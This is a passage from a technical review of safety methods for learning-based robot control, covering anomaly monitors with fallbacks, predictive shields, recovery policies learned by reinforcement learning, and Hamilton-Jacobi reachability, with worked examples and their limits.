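For the main experiment, Sinha and colleagues trained a network on 40,000 images from clear mornings to estimate an aircraft's heading and its distance from the runway's centre line. In a flight simulator, the aircraft taxied at 5 metres a second and had to stay within 6 metres of the line. In 20 runs without the new method, rain began after 20 seconds and the aircraft ran off the runway every time.

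The fallback was to brake to a stop. Vision counted as failed when the estimate was off by more than 1.3 metres or 7 degrees. The anomaly score was the reconstruction error of an *autoencoder*, a second network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. This network was trained only on images from clear mornings, so it reconstructed other scenes poorly. Each run had a one-in-three chance of a disturbance such as darkness, rain or snow, with random severity. The team used 100 runs for calibration and 900 for testing.

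The share of missed failures stayed within the limit at every setting, and false alarms were close to zero even with a limit of 5 per cent. With a limit of 10 per cent, no aircraft left the runway. More than 80 per cent of the aircraft that the fallback stopped would otherwise have failed. Since only about a third of the calibration runs had a disturbance, the threshold was probably set using only about thirty failures, compared with 40,000 training images.

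However, the weather in the test runs came from the same random generator as the weather in the calibration runs. The experiment therefore shows that the method works when its assumption holds, but not how well the monitor would work in fog or low sun. The method also cannot switch back to normal operation after an alarm. A snow shower could stop every aircraft on an airfield until somebody restarted them, much as the blackout left Waymo's cars waiting for the same few people.

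### gatekeeper and its committed trajectories

MPC combines planning and safety in one optimisation problem, which can be slow to solve. Agrawal, Chen and Panagou (2022), in *gatekeeper*, leave the planning to existing software and add a separate check, which runs again whenever new sensor data arrive:

1. The planner proposes a route for the next few seconds, possibly through space that the sensors have not covered yet.
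2. The gatekeeper program simulates the machine following this route up to a switching time and then obeying a backup controller.
3. The simulated path is valid if it stays in the region that the sensors show to be safe and ends in a *backup set*, where the backup controller can keep the machine safe from then on.
4. The program commits to the valid path with the latest switching time. If it finds none, the machine continues on the path it committed to before, which already ends safely.

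The simulation has to cover only a few seconds, because the backup set takes care of everything after that.

Agrawal and colleagues use the example of a drone that traces the edge of a wildfire. Hovering is not a safe state because the fire spreads. The backup controller instead flies the drone directly away from the fire, faster than the fire can spread, and the backup set consists of states in which the drone is far enough from the fire and moving away fast enough. The team also flew real quadrotors among unknown obstacles. The drones mapped their surroundings as they flew, and the program corrected a human pilot's commands to prevent collisions. In simulations, the check was roughly 3 to 10 times faster than MPC.

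The main limitation Agrawal and colleagues name is that their method needs a backup controller and a backup set, which do not exist for every robot and environment. Their proof also assumes that whatever the sensors show to be safe is safe, and that later data never reverse this classification. For the wildfire, this requires a known maximum rate of spread. If wind drives the fire faster than that, a committed path can end in the flames. The program copes well with places the camera has not seen, but it would treat a burning slope as safe if the camera showed it as clear. The method from Sinha's team can handle camera errors, as long as the monitor detects them in time.

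### If the alarm comes late

When the alarm goes off, that method uses the fallback plan from the step before. If vision failed three steps before the alarm, the controller calculated this plan from a false position, and the theorem no longer applies. Whether the delay in detection matters depends on the machine. An aircraft taxiing at 5 metres a second and pointing 10 degrees off course takes almost seven seconds to drift from the centre line to the limit. A drone just above the ground has far less time.

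Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, measured how long a failing robot remains recoverable. They saved the state of simulated robot arms at short intervals, then tried different responses from the saved states. The arm either carried on or ran a short script in which it paused, let go of any object it was holding and drew back. Of 66 failed runs in one set of tasks, only 14 contained a moment from which carrying on would probably have succeeded at least half the time. Adding the script as an option raised the number to 34. In the other 32 runs, even a perfectly accurate alarm would not have helped at any of the moments tested unless the robot had some further response. In some other settings, the script made recovery less likely.

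Sounding the alarm earlier usually means more false alarms. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculate how many a robot can afford if it responds to each alarm by stopping and starting again. Let p be the share of runs that fail, s the average saving per failed run from stopping early, and c the cost of a false alarm. The break-even rate of false alarms among successful runs is

f = (p/(1 − p)) × (s/c).

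If 10 per cent of runs fail and s is a fifth of c, the break-even false-alarm rate is 2.2 per cent. In the study's experiments, even a detector that recognised every failure immediately would break even at a false-alarm rate of only 2.0 to 3.3 per cent. The real monitors scored well on the usual measures of accuracy, yet in 15 comparisons none did better than never intervening. Here s and c measure time and resets, and every failure in the study was a robot that ran out of time. For a machine that can injure someone, c is the same but s is far larger, so many more false alarms are worth accepting.

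Monitors can do well in a narrow task. In *RoboMonitor* (2026), the monitor on a real reel-packing robot detected 15 of 18 failures, the robot recovered from 13 of them, and there were no false triggers in 40 trials. The failures that monitors miss are often ones their designers did not think to check for. In one run in *RoboMATCH* (2026), a cardboard box visibly shifted without setting off an alarm, because the rules covered only the distance between the fingers and the box and the vertical movement of the shoe the robot was packing. In two other runs the robot halted because one distance measurement was unavailable. In *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025), the robot's own movement blurred its camera images and set off false alarms.

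A monitor can gain time by estimating the risk of a proposed action before the robot carries it out, as the one in *ReAP* (2026) does. This helps because a scene may look normal until the action causes a problem. However, the estimate depends on a prediction of the action's result, which comes from another model that can be wrong. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that designers give every monitored condition a required response and a deadline. Such a deadline would have exposed the problem with the car on snow, which got its first clear evidence of low grip too late to stop.

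### If one event breaks both vision and the fallback

A fallback that does not use the camera can still fail for the same reason the camera does. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots that use AI, warns that a shared fault in sensing, modelling or timing can invalidate both the check on an action and the assumptions behind the fallback.

Snow on the runway, one of the disturbances in the taxiing experiment, could be such a shared cause. It leads to errors in the network's output, and on a real runway it also reduces grip, but braking strength is constant in the controller's model. By the braking formula, stopping from 5 metres a second takes 1.6 metres with μ = 0.8 and 4.2 metres with μ = 0.3. A slow aircraft has room for the difference, but the difference grows with the square of the speed, so in a faster machine the fallback could allow too little distance to stop even if the alarm came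 on time. If the designers planned for the lowest grip, the aircraft, like the car, would also have to go more slowly on dry days.

The method also assumes that the measurements still available after a camera failure are accurate. On Hitomi, the software corrected the gyroscopes with a bias estimate that came from the star tracker, so the gyroscopes were less independent of the star tracker than they seemed. Designers therefore have to check where a backup sensor gets its calibration, as well as whether it has its own hardware.

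### Choosing among several fallbacks

A machine with several different fallbacks is less likely to lose them all at once, but it needs time to choose between them. The robot in *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* tries three in turn, first waiting four or five seconds in case an obstruction goes away. The first two strategies were usually not enough, and the third succeeded much more often. A robot arm usually has time to try fallbacks in order, but a drone in the air may get only one attempt.

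*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024), which Sinha also worked on, uses a fast detector to flag anomalies and a slower language model to choose the fallback. The machine keeps moving while the language model runs, so some fallbacks could become impossible before it chooses. The controller therefore plans a path to each recovery set and makes all these paths identical for the first K steps, where K is the time the language model needs. This extends the 2023 method, in which the paths shared only their first action, to paths that share their first few seconds. A larger K leaves fewer places from which every fallback is still possible, so a slower language model makes the machine more cautious.

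In *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025) run the slow models before any alarm. During normal flight, a model that interprets images looks for possible landing places, such as empty flat roofs, which takes about 6 seconds per query on their drone. A language model lists dangers to avoid, such as people or high temperatures, in 4 to 16 seconds. After an alarm, the drone only has to check the saved landing places against these dangers and plan a path. This takes about 1.3 seconds, in which a drone flying at 10 metres a second covers 13 metres. If the drone finds no safe path to one place, it tries the next.

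The check for dangers compares a description of the surroundings with each danger on the list, using a threshold that conformal prediction sets from descriptions of safe scenes. Ganai and colleagues tried several language-processing models for the comparison. The model that did best on invented scenes for an autonomous boat was 97 per cent accurate there (averaged over safe and unsafe scenes), but only 73 per cent accurate on data from a real walking robot in a room under construction. Another model scored 72 per cent on the boat scenes and 90 per cent on the robot data. Designers therefore cannot assume that a model that works in one setting will work in another.

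Conditions can also change during a mission. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024) describes a robot that switches to a more cautious controller when people or vehicles around it behave unusually. Conformal prediction calibrates the switch, but it uses past trajectories. Engineers would need to know the taxiing aircraft's true position at each failure to recalibrate its camera monitor during operation, and an aircraft with that information would not need the camera to find its position.

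The fallbacks that Ganai and colleagues prepare suit a drone whose camera still works but whose surroundings have become dangerous, for instance when the roof it was heading for is on fire. The drone needs cameras and an object detector to tell a safe roof from a burning one. If the camera fails, the drone needs a landing place it can reach without vision, so the controller must keep such a place within reach before any failure occurs.

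## Reinforcement learning with a recovery policy in reserve

A robot that learns by trial and error also has to remain able to return to safety, because any action it has not tried before could start an emergency. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, proposed checking before every action that the robot can still return. The robot has a learned policy for its task, which can be any neural network, and a recovery policy. It also has an invariant set, a set of states within the constraints that the robot never leaves as long as it follows the recovery policy. For a cart that balances a pole, this set could be the states in which the pole is nearly upright and nearly still.

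At every step, the program does the following:

1. It simulates the action that the learned policy proposes.
2. From the resulting state, it simulates the recovery policy for up to N steps.
3. If the simulated robot enters the invariant set without first breaking a constraint, the real robot carries out the proposed action. Otherwise the robot follows the recovery policy for one step, and the program checks again.

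If the robot starts in the invariant set and the simulation is exact, the robot always has a way back to the set. Either the program has just confirmed one, or the robot is following the last one the program confirmed. Simulating a single path takes far less computing than proving safety in advance for every state, which can become exponentially harder as the number of state variables grows.

The recovery policy can also be trained with reinforcement learning. If it is poor, the simulations fail more often, so the robot becomes more cautious but not less safe. Bastani gives the example of a running robot whose recovery policy brings it to a standstill. The robot seldom has to stop completely, because the learned policy regains control as soon as its proposed actions pass the check again.

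All this requires an exact, deterministic transition model. Several successors relax this requirement. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes a robust version for systems with random disturbances and a dynamic version that searches for the way back with the highest reward. It notes that these methods all need a description of the safe states for planning.

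A statistical version runs many random simulations before each action and requires all of them to end safely. A recovery that fails with probability ε passes all K simulations with probability (1 − ε)^K. Ruling out a failure probability of one in 10,000 with 99 per cent confidence requires (1 − ε)^K to be below 0.01, which takes about 46,000 simulations for every action.

### Gaussian processes as a learned model

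Goodall and Belardinelli replace these samples with a formula and the known model with a learned one. They use *Gaussian processes*, a statistical method that estimates an unknown function from measurements and gives an uncertainty for each estimate. The robot's program has one Gaussian process for each state variable. Each takes the current state and action and predicts the change in its variable as a bell curve, whose centre is the estimate and whose width shows the uncertainty.

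The method assumes that similar inputs have similar results. How similar depends on a length scale ℓ, which the program fits to the data. After a single noise-free measurement, the uncertainty at a distance r from it is

σ(r) = α√(1 − e^(−r²/ℓ²)),

where α is the uncertainty before any measurement. At a tenth of the length scale, the uncertainty is 10 per cent of α, at one length scale 80 per cent, and at three practically 100. Far from all its data, the model predicts that the state will not change and attaches the maximum uncertainty to that prediction.

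The shield uses these predictions as follows:

1. It starts from the measured state, with a small spread for sensor noise.
2. It predicts the result of the proposed action, followed by the recovery policy for a fixed number of steps, 20 by default. The uncertainty at each step carries over into the next.
3. Around each predicted state it draws an ellipsoid, which is larger the more uncertain the prediction is and the smaller the permitted risk.
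4. If every ellipsoid lies within the constraints and the last one lies within the invariant set, the robot carries out the proposed action. Otherwise the recovery policy acts.
5. The program records the result and refits the Gaussian processes from time to time.

The learned policy trains inside the model, in simulated 16-step runs that start from recorded states, so its mistakes there do no damage. For cart-pole, the formula took about a twentieth as long as a check with 5,000 samples, and that many samples cannot rule out risks smaller than about one in 1,000.

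### What the theorem assumes

The shield accepts a small risk at each step, and its guarantee adds up these risks. Goodall and Belardinelli need three assumptions about the robot and the model for the ellipsoids to represent the risks correctly.

The first is that the dynamics are smooth, so a small change in the state or action causes only a limited change in the result. This is true of many machines, but may not hold when a machine touches the ground or another object.

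The model's uncertainty must also be *calibrated*, meaning that, with high probability, the real result differs from the model's prediction by no more than a fixed multiple of that uncertainty. An inaccurate model can still meet this condition if its uncertainty is large where its errors are large.

Finally, the spread of possible states must stay close to a bell curve throughout the forecast. The formula uses only the curve's centre and width, so it misses lopsidedness and heavy tails. Goodall and Belardinelli tested for a bell curve with 5,000 samples per step. Most of the steps they list for cart-pole passed, but in their first obstacle task the forecast was measurably lopsided at each of the last nine steps. The lopsidedness was slight, and a test with this many samples detects even small departures. But small departures matter most in the far tails, and a shield that works with risks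 of one in 10,000 depends on those tails. The samples also came from the Gaussian process, so the test could not show how the real system's states spread.

### Ten simulated tasks

Goodall and Belardinelli tested the shield on ten simulated tasks, with five training runs each. They compared it with Bastani's original method and the dynamic version, and gave both of these methods the exact model and an environment without noise or disturbances. They also compared it with CPO and PPO-Lag, which had no model and limited violations only on average. The table shows the average reward for four of the tasks, with the probability of staying safe at the end of training in brackets.

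| Task | Gaussian process shield | Bastani's shield | Dynamic version | CPO | PPO-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive up a hill without hitting a wall | 91 (100%) | 85 (100%) | 81 (100%) | −30 (99.5%) | 73 (88%) |
| Balance a pole while moving | 31 (100%) | 43 (100%) | 65 (100%) | 152 (98%) | 171 (81%) |
| Steer round two obstacles | 16 (100%) | −1 (100%) | 11 (100%) | 9 (92%) | 33 (0%) |
| Hop forward on one leg | 1,000 (100%) | 1,000 (100%) | 1,000 (100%) | 1,005 (98%) | 624 (0%) |

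All three shields ended with perfect safety in all ten tasks. The new one achieved this without the exact model, and its rewards were at least as high as those of the other two in most tasks. Its safety was also better than its theorem guarantees, which, with a permitted risk of one in 10,000 per step, is only 98 per cent over the 200 steps of a cart-pole run and 90 per cent over the 1,000 steps of the hill task.

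These figures describe the end of training. Early on, the agent violated constraints while the Gaussian processes were still poorly calibrated. The program also starts with random experience, which somebody has to collect before the shield can work. On a real robot, a shield would be most useful during that early period.

The perfect score on the hopping task is misleading. The simulated robot has one leg and 11 state variables, and it earns one point for each step it stays upright, plus a bonus for moving forward. The shield overrode the learned policy at all 1,000 steps, so the robot stood still and collected 1,000 points. Goodall and Belardinelli explain that the invariant set was extremely small compared with the range of states the robot passes through when hopping, and the shield classified nearly every state as unrecoverable.

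### What the designers computed in advance

The shield learns the dynamics but not the recovery policy or the invariant set. Goodall and Belardinelli assume that the designers supply both, and in their experiments they computed both from the simulator's own dynamics. For cart-pole, they approximated the equations of motion near the upright position with linear ones and derived a feedback controller from them. They then used a software tool to compute a set of states that the system never leaves under this controller, given the known limits on disturbances and noise. Although the learning program was not given the masses and lengths, its safety depended on calculations that used them.

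Nobody could calculate such a set exactly for the hopping robot, so Goodall and Belardinelli enlarged an ellipsoid step by step and tested each size with 256 simulated runs. If none of the 256 runs fails, the formula (1 − ε)^K gives 99 per cent confidence only that the failure probability is below about 1.8 per cent. That bound is much looser than the one-in-10,000 risk limit that the shield applies at each step.

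Some machines require designers to know much less in advance. Unlike a balancing robot, the agent in the obstacle tasks has a simple recovery policy, which is to brake. The agent is a point that can stop and then stay there, so designers can be confident that the policy works without knowing the dynamics precisely. They still need the forecast to show that the point will stop in time.

### If the motor weakens later

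Goodall and Belardinelli kept the dynamics fixed in each task, so their experiments do not show what happens if a robot changes after its designers have computed the invariant set. A simple balancing problem illustrates this. Suppose a cart carries a pole, a light rod with a weight at the top, and its motor can accelerate it at up to a = 2 m/s². If the pole leans by a small angle θ (in radians), the cart has to accelerate at more than gθ to overcome gravity and bring it back. A motionless pole is therefore recoverable only if θ is less than a/g, or 11.7 degrees. If wear then reduces the motor's maximum to 1.4 m/s², the limit falls to 8.2 degrees, but the stored set still includes angles up to 11.7 degrees.

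A motionless pole leaning 10 degrees would now fall whatever the cart did. Bastani's check would accept this state even with an updated model, because its simulation stops as soon as the robot enters the invariant set. The shield of Goodall and Belardinelli continues its forecast to the last step. If its Gaussian processes have been fitted to data from the weaker motor, a half-second forecast would show the pole falling out of the old set. But at 8.5 degrees, the pole would fall so slowly at first that it would still be inside the old set after half a second, and the shield would accept a state from which the pole cannot recover. In practice, computed sets are often smaller than the true limit, so a small change may not invalidate them.

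The recovery policy could also become unsuitable. Even if an updated model revealed this, the shield would have no other policy to switch to. In the terms used for the drone, wear could make the safe set too large and break the recovery policy at the same time.

The Gaussian processes may also be slow to learn about the change. Zhao and colleagues criticize an earlier method because old observations may become invalid when the dynamics change. Suppose the model holds 500 measurements of full throttle from the healthy motor, at 2.0 m/s², and 100 from the worn one, at 1.4 m/s². It would predict about 1.9 m/s².

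The model's uncertainty estimate would hardly help, because in a Gaussian process with fixed settings it depends on where the measurements were taken, not on their values. A hundred new measurements that contradict the old ones therefore make the model more confident. Refitting the noise setting would correct some of this, but it would widen the forecasts for every state. Discarding old data would help more, though the model would then have less data on states the agent has not visited recently.

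Goodall and Belardinelli suggest that future work could compute or improve the recovery policy during operation. They propose this for cases where no policy exists beforehand, but it would also help a robot that has changed.

### Allowing for every disturbance within a bound

Designers can instead plan for the wear from the start. The filter by van Wijk and colleagues places a widening tube around each predicted recovery path. It relies on a fixed disturbance bound ξ and does not learn the dynamics.

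This bound enters the calculation in three places. The set in which the recovery ends must be invariant under every disturbance up to ξ, not just under the model. The tube's width is proportional to ξ. The filter also tightens its condition on the present action, because the disturbance already affects the system while that action takes effect. These changes add little computing time, since the filter can calculate the tube's width in advance.

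If the motor loses up to 0.6 m/s² of acceleration, the loss acts on the pole as a disturbance of at most that size. A designer who allows for it would set the limit at (2 − 0.6)/9.81 radians, or 8.2 degrees, from the start. The robot would then stay safe when the motor weakened, without having to detect the change. But it would have to keep the pole within 8.2 degrees even while the motor was new.

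The guarantee does not hold beyond the bound. If the motor dropped to 1 m/s², the true limit would be 5.8 degrees, and a pole leaning 7 degrees would fall even though the filter classified it as safe. The filter starts each forecast from the latest measured state, so it accounts for errors that have already happened. But it keeps using the old ξ for the future, however large those errors were.

van Wijk and colleagues tested the method on a simulated spacecraft that must not turn faster than 1 radian a second. A disturbance of 0.1 rad/s² in a constantly changing direction drove the craft over the limit several times with the standard version of the filter, but not with the robust one.

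The same example also shows how easily a bound on disturbances can exceed what a recovery policy can handle. A steady disturbance of 0.1 rad/s² about either of the craft's two heavier axes amounts to a torque of 1.2 newton-metres, but the craft can apply only 1 newton-metre about each axis. Even under the recovery policy, a craft that started at rest would reach the speed limit after a minute. That disturbance would be within the bound, so it would be false to assume that the recovery policy can withstand every disturbance the bound allows. The simulation did not reveal this because its disturbance kept changing direction.

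### Recovery RL: learning from recorded violations

For some tasks, such as pulling one block out of a pile with a robot arm using camera images, nobody can write down the dynamics or the dangerous states. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) had the robot learn both the dangerous states and the recovery policy from recorded violations.

They collected these recordings on purpose. In the navigation tasks, a simple program repeatedly steered the agent into the nearest obstacle. In the block task, it moved the gripper towards the target with random errors, so that blocks sometimes fell over. Of the 20,000 steps recorded in that task, 363 contained a violation.

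From this record, a neural network called a *safety critic* learns to estimate the risk Q of each action in each state:

Q(now) = c + (1 − c) × γ × (average Q at the next step).

Here c is 1 if a violation is happening now and 0 otherwise, and the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later violations less weight. If Q for the task policy's proposed action is above a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. The recovery policy is trained to make Q as small as possible. All three parts continue to learn while the robot works.

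The discount and the threshold determine how early recovery can begin. In one navigation task, the discount γ was 0.65 and the threshold was 0.2. A violation certain to occur in three steps has a risk value of 0.65³, or 0.27, which triggers recovery, while one four steps away has a value of 0.18, which does not. Three steps are enough for an agent that can reverse almost at once, as this one could, but a heavy vehicle might already be too close to avoid the violation.

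Thananjeyan and colleagues also relabel the task policy's training data. When the recovery policy takes over, the program records the result as if the task policy's proposed action had caused it, so the task policy learns that a risky proposal leads to a detour. Without this relabelling, the task policy kept proposing the same unsafe actions and rarely completed the task.

In six simulated tasks, the method's ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times better than that of the best of five earlier methods. It was 3 times better on a surgical robot that had to steer round obstacles using camera images. This was a large improvement at the time, but the ratio measures how efficiently the robot learns rather than whether it is safe, since a robot that succeeds twice as often with the same number of collisions doubles its ratio.

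### When the risk estimate is wrong

Zhao and colleagues object that the pretrained critic is not guaranteed to recognise unsafe actions. They argue that the recovery policy is therefore biased and violations are inevitable. The critic's risk estimate both triggers the recovery policy and guides it. If the critic underestimates the risk in part of the workspace, it does not trigger recovery there, and the recovery policy may even steer the robot towards that area because the risk appears low.

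Thananjeyan and colleagues saw almost no violations in two of the navigation tasks, so "inevitable" is too strong for the easiest tasks. In the other tasks, they counted how often the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened. In the block task, it was in control for more than 95 per cent of violations. The critic had detected the danger in those cases, but either it did so too late or the recovery policy could not avert the violation, and the count does not distinguish between the two. When a second arm moved in and out of the workspace, the share fell to between 27 and 55 per cent. On the surgical robot it was zero, so the critic had failed to detect the danger every time.

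These cases need different repairs. A robot whose critic recognises danger but whose recovery fails could call a person instead, as Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest, if the person can respond quickly enough. This would not have helped the surgical robot, because it would not have called anyone.

A learned recovery policy can also fail because of its training goal. *SafeExplorer* (2026) describes a recovery policy for Ant, a simulated walking robot, that was unreliable even though it had been trained in advance on exactly the dynamics it would later face. Its reward penalized large motor commands, so it learned to avoid them, but Ant needs strong corrections to regain its balance.

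### Learned recovery on changed robots

Some later experiments did change the dynamics. Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) observed in *MESA* that changing a robot's dynamics leaves the forbidden states the same but alters which actions lead to them. They therefore trained a safety critic on recordings from many simulated robots with different dynamics, so that it could adapt quickly to new dynamics. In tests that included poles of unfamiliar length and walking robots with disabled joints, the method cut violations by up to half.

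However, the critic needs recordings from the changed robot to adapt. This dataset can be 10 to 100 times smaller than the original, but somebody has to collect it after the joint fails and before the robot returns to work. This suits a robot that goes through a test bay after each repair. If a joint fails during a task, the robot has only the old critic for the next few seconds.

*SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) addresses situations the critic has seldom seen. Its critic estimates both the risk of an action and how much evidence supports that estimate, and the recovery policy takes over if the risk is high or there is little evidence. Shithil and Liu tested the method on two simulated tasks and on a real robot arm plugging in a USB connector, under both familiar and altered conditions. It had 13 to 57 per cent fewer unsafe events than earlier recovery-based learning. They offer no formal guarantee,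 and even the largest reduction left 43 per cent of the unsafe events.

The evidence estimate determines only when the recovery begins. The recovery policy learned from human demonstrations that start close to failure and lead back to safer states, and its training reward accounts for predicted risk but not uncertainty. In an unfamiliar situation, control may therefore pass from one policy with no experience of it to another. Handing over still makes sense if the recovery policy's movements are gentler, but the evidence estimate does not measure this.

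A lack of evidence is also a poor sign of a worn motor. The robot can be in a state it has often visited and choose an action it has often taken there, so the critic has plenty of evidence, all of it collected before the motor wore down. A shield can detect such a change only from the robot's actual motion. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) describes a program that infers the hidden parameters of the dynamics from that motion.

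## Recomputing the safe set while the robot operates

A robot whose motor has worn needs a new safe set and perhaps a new recovery policy. *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* computes the largest safe set allowed by a given transition model, constraint set and disturbance bound, along with a policy for staying inside it. A robot that could repeat this calculation with an updated model would depend much less on what its designers assumed before deployment, but the calculation has been far too slow for most robots.

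### A game against the worst disturbance

Suppose a quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors, moves only up and down in a room. Full thrust slows its fall at 5 m/s², and forces missing from the model, such as draughts, can change this by up to 1.5 m/s². Hamilton–Jacobi reachability treats the rest of the flight as a game. The controller chooses the thrust to keep the lowest height the quadrotor reaches as high as possible, while an imaginary opponent chooses the disturbance to make that height as low as possible. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) describes a version in which the opponent may react to the controller's present action but cannot foresee later ones.

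The *value* V of a state is the smallest margin that occurs if both sides play perfectly. For a quadrotor falling at speed v from height z, the best moves are obvious: full thrust on one side and the strongest downward push on the other. The fall then slows at 3.5 m/s², and the lowest height is

V = z − v²/(2 × 3.5).

At a height of 1 metre and a speed of 2 m/s, V is 0.43 metres. At 3 m/s it is −0.29 metres, so the quadrotor would hit the floor. The safe set contains the states where V is not negative. The formula, which leaves out the ceiling, has the same form as the barrier function for the braking car, with the disturbance bound subtracted from the available braking.

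Most machines have no such formula, so a program divides the state space into a grid and calculates V at every point. It starts with the present margin, here the height, and then repeatedly applies the rule

V(x) = min{margin(x), max over actions of min over disturbances of V(next state)}.

V accounts for one step into the future after the first round, two steps after the second, and so on. The program stops when V no longer changes. The recovery policy is to take the best action at each point, so recomputing the safe set always updates the policy too.

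### The cost of each extra variable

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) notes that a grid with M points for each of n state variables has Mⁿ points in total. With 51 points per variable, the grid has 2,601 points for two variables, about 6.8 million for four and 17.6 billion for six. A full model of a quadrotor usually has twelve state variables.

Engineers have therefore usually computed the set once, before deployment, and stored it as a table. *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics* (Shih, Meier and Rai) cites a four-variable system whose set took three days to compute. Faster hardware and software have changed this for small models. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) presents a program for graphics processors that solves a three-variable pursuit problem 112 times a second. A four-variable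 problem takes 16 milliseconds on a coarse grid of 31 points per variable and 0.22 seconds with 51 points.

The number of grid points still grows exponentially with the number of variables. At the same speed per grid point, a problem with six variables and 51 points for each would take more than nine minutes. Storing one number per grid point would take 70 gigabytes, and the processor in the test had 20 gigabytes of memory. Weekly and Bayen recommend other methods for problems with more than four variables.

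### Learning the disturbance bound in flight

In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) built a system that recomputes a quadrotor's safe set from flight data. They split the quadrotor's vertical motion into a known part and an unknown acceleration d(x), which depends on height and speed. The program measures d by subtracting the model's predicted acceleration from the measured acceleration. As in the recovery-based shield, Gaussian processes then estimate d for every state.

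The disturbance bound at each state is the range that contains d with 95 per cent probability, or 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the estimate. The program solves the game with this bound to compute the safe set. Inside the set, a learning controller may take any action, and at the edge the recovery policy takes over. As data accumulate, the bound usually narrows and the safe set grows.

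Each recalculation took about two seconds, even though the model had only two variables, so Fisac and colleagues added a runtime monitor that checks the bound against new measurements between updates. The monitor relies on a theorem about the contours of V. The states where V is at least 0.5, for example, are those from which the quadrotor can always stop half a metre above the floor. To leave this smaller set, it would have to cross the contour where V is exactly 0.5. If the true disturbance is within the bound everywhere on that contour, the recovery policy can prevent the crossing, however wrong the model is closer to the floor. The quadrotor can therefore stay safe with a partly wrong model, as long as it retreats to a set whose edge lies where the model is right.

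The full version of the monitor calculates the probability that at least one contour of V, at a level between zero and V's current value, is reliable along its whole length. If this probability falls below a threshold, the recovery policy takes over. The calculation must cover many points on each contour jointly, but the available numerical methods could handle only about 25, too few for a useful estimate.

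In flight, the team used a simpler check, which computes the probability that d lies within the bound at the current state. Suppose d was first estimated at zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², giving a bound of ±0.98 m/s². If new measurements move the estimate to 0.5, the probability falls from 95 to 83 per cent, and if they move it to 1.0, it falls to 48 per cent. When the probability is below the threshold, the recovery policy steers the robot towards states with a higher V. The check guarantees only that V is unlikely to fall at that moment, not that a reliable contour exists further in.

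### A fan near the floor

Fisac and colleagues first tested the basic filter with a fixed bound of ±1.5 m/s². They started the learning controller in mid-air with all its settings at zero, so the quadrotor dropped. The recovery policy applied full thrust and stopped its fall just above the floor. After about a minute of such interventions, the learner could roughly follow a path between heights of 1.5 and 0.1 metres, and the quadrotor had never crashed.

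In the second test, the program first updated its disturbance bound after only 10 seconds of data, which produced a safe set that was too large. Soon afterwards, the measured disturbances repeatedly came close to the edge of the new bound, and the monitor kept the quadrotor away from the floor. An update based on 20 seconds of data produced a set of intermediate size, smaller than the previous one but larger than the cautious initial set, and the monitor did not have to intervene again.

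For the third test, the team used a lighter quadrotor and a bound of ±2 m/s². After 45 seconds they switched on a fan on the floor, pointed sideways and slightly upwards, so the wind was strongest near the floor. Staying level in the wind used some of the motors' power, which disturbed the vertical motion. Without the monitor, the quadrotor hit the floor several times. With the monitor, it detected the discrepancy, turned back and stayed out of the wind for the rest of the flight.

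The team had switched off recomputation for the fan test, so the retreat alone prevented the collisions. The wind also weakened in the direction in which V increased, which helped the retreat. V is highest well away from both floor and ceiling. If the fan had blown across the middle of the room, the same policy could have steered the quadrotor into the wind. A motion-capture system supplied the quadrotor's exact position throughout, which a robot outdoors would not have.

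### Checking only the present state

A robot does not need to know its whole safe set, only whether its present state belongs to it. Shih and colleagues use this to avoid the grid. Before deployment, they use reinforcement learning to train a recovery policy that takes both the state and an uncertain physical parameter as inputs, such as the mass of a load. During operation, the program repeats four steps:

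1. It takes the range of parameter values that the data so far make plausible, typically two standard deviations on either side of the best estimate.
2. It simulates the recovery policy from the present state for many values in this range and records the smallest distance to an obstacle in any simulation.
3. If this distance is above a small threshold, the robot may take any action. Otherwise it follows the recovery policy.
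4. It uses the resulting movement to update the range.

The range is wide at first, so the robot starts cautiously and becomes less cautious as it learns. In one simulation, a car had to steer around an obstacle to reach a goal. Its model assumed a speed of 1.8 m/s, but the true speed was 2.0 m/s. With a safe set computed for exactly 1.8 m/s, the car turned too late and hit the obstacle. With a safe set computed for the initial range of 1.2 to 2.4 m/s and never updated, it turned so early that it missed the goal. When the safe set was updated during the drive, the car avoided the obstacle and reached the goal.

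Shih and colleagues then simulated robot arms and a quadrotor whose mass was uncertain. The table shows how often the robots avoided the obstacle from difficult starting positions when the true mass was up to 30 per cent below the assumed mass. Each figure comes from 200 trials.

| System | State variables | Fixed safe set | With updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm with two links | 4 | 85% | 99.5% |
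| Arm with three links | 6 | 27.5% | 39.5% |
| Arm with three links and damped joints | 6 | 64.5% | 87% |
| Quadrotor | 8 | 85% | 95% |

From random starting positions, the robots seldom came near the obstacle, and the two methods differed by at most five percentage points.

The updates helped in every difficult case, but the undamped three-link arm still collided in six trials out of ten. Uncertainty about the mass explains only part of this, because the arm avoided the obstacle in only 53 per cent of trials even when the true mass was at most 10 per cent below the assumed one. The larger cause was probably a poor recovery policy, which better knowledge of the mass cannot make up for. Shih and colleagues observe that damping makes a good policy easier to learn, and this arm had no damping.

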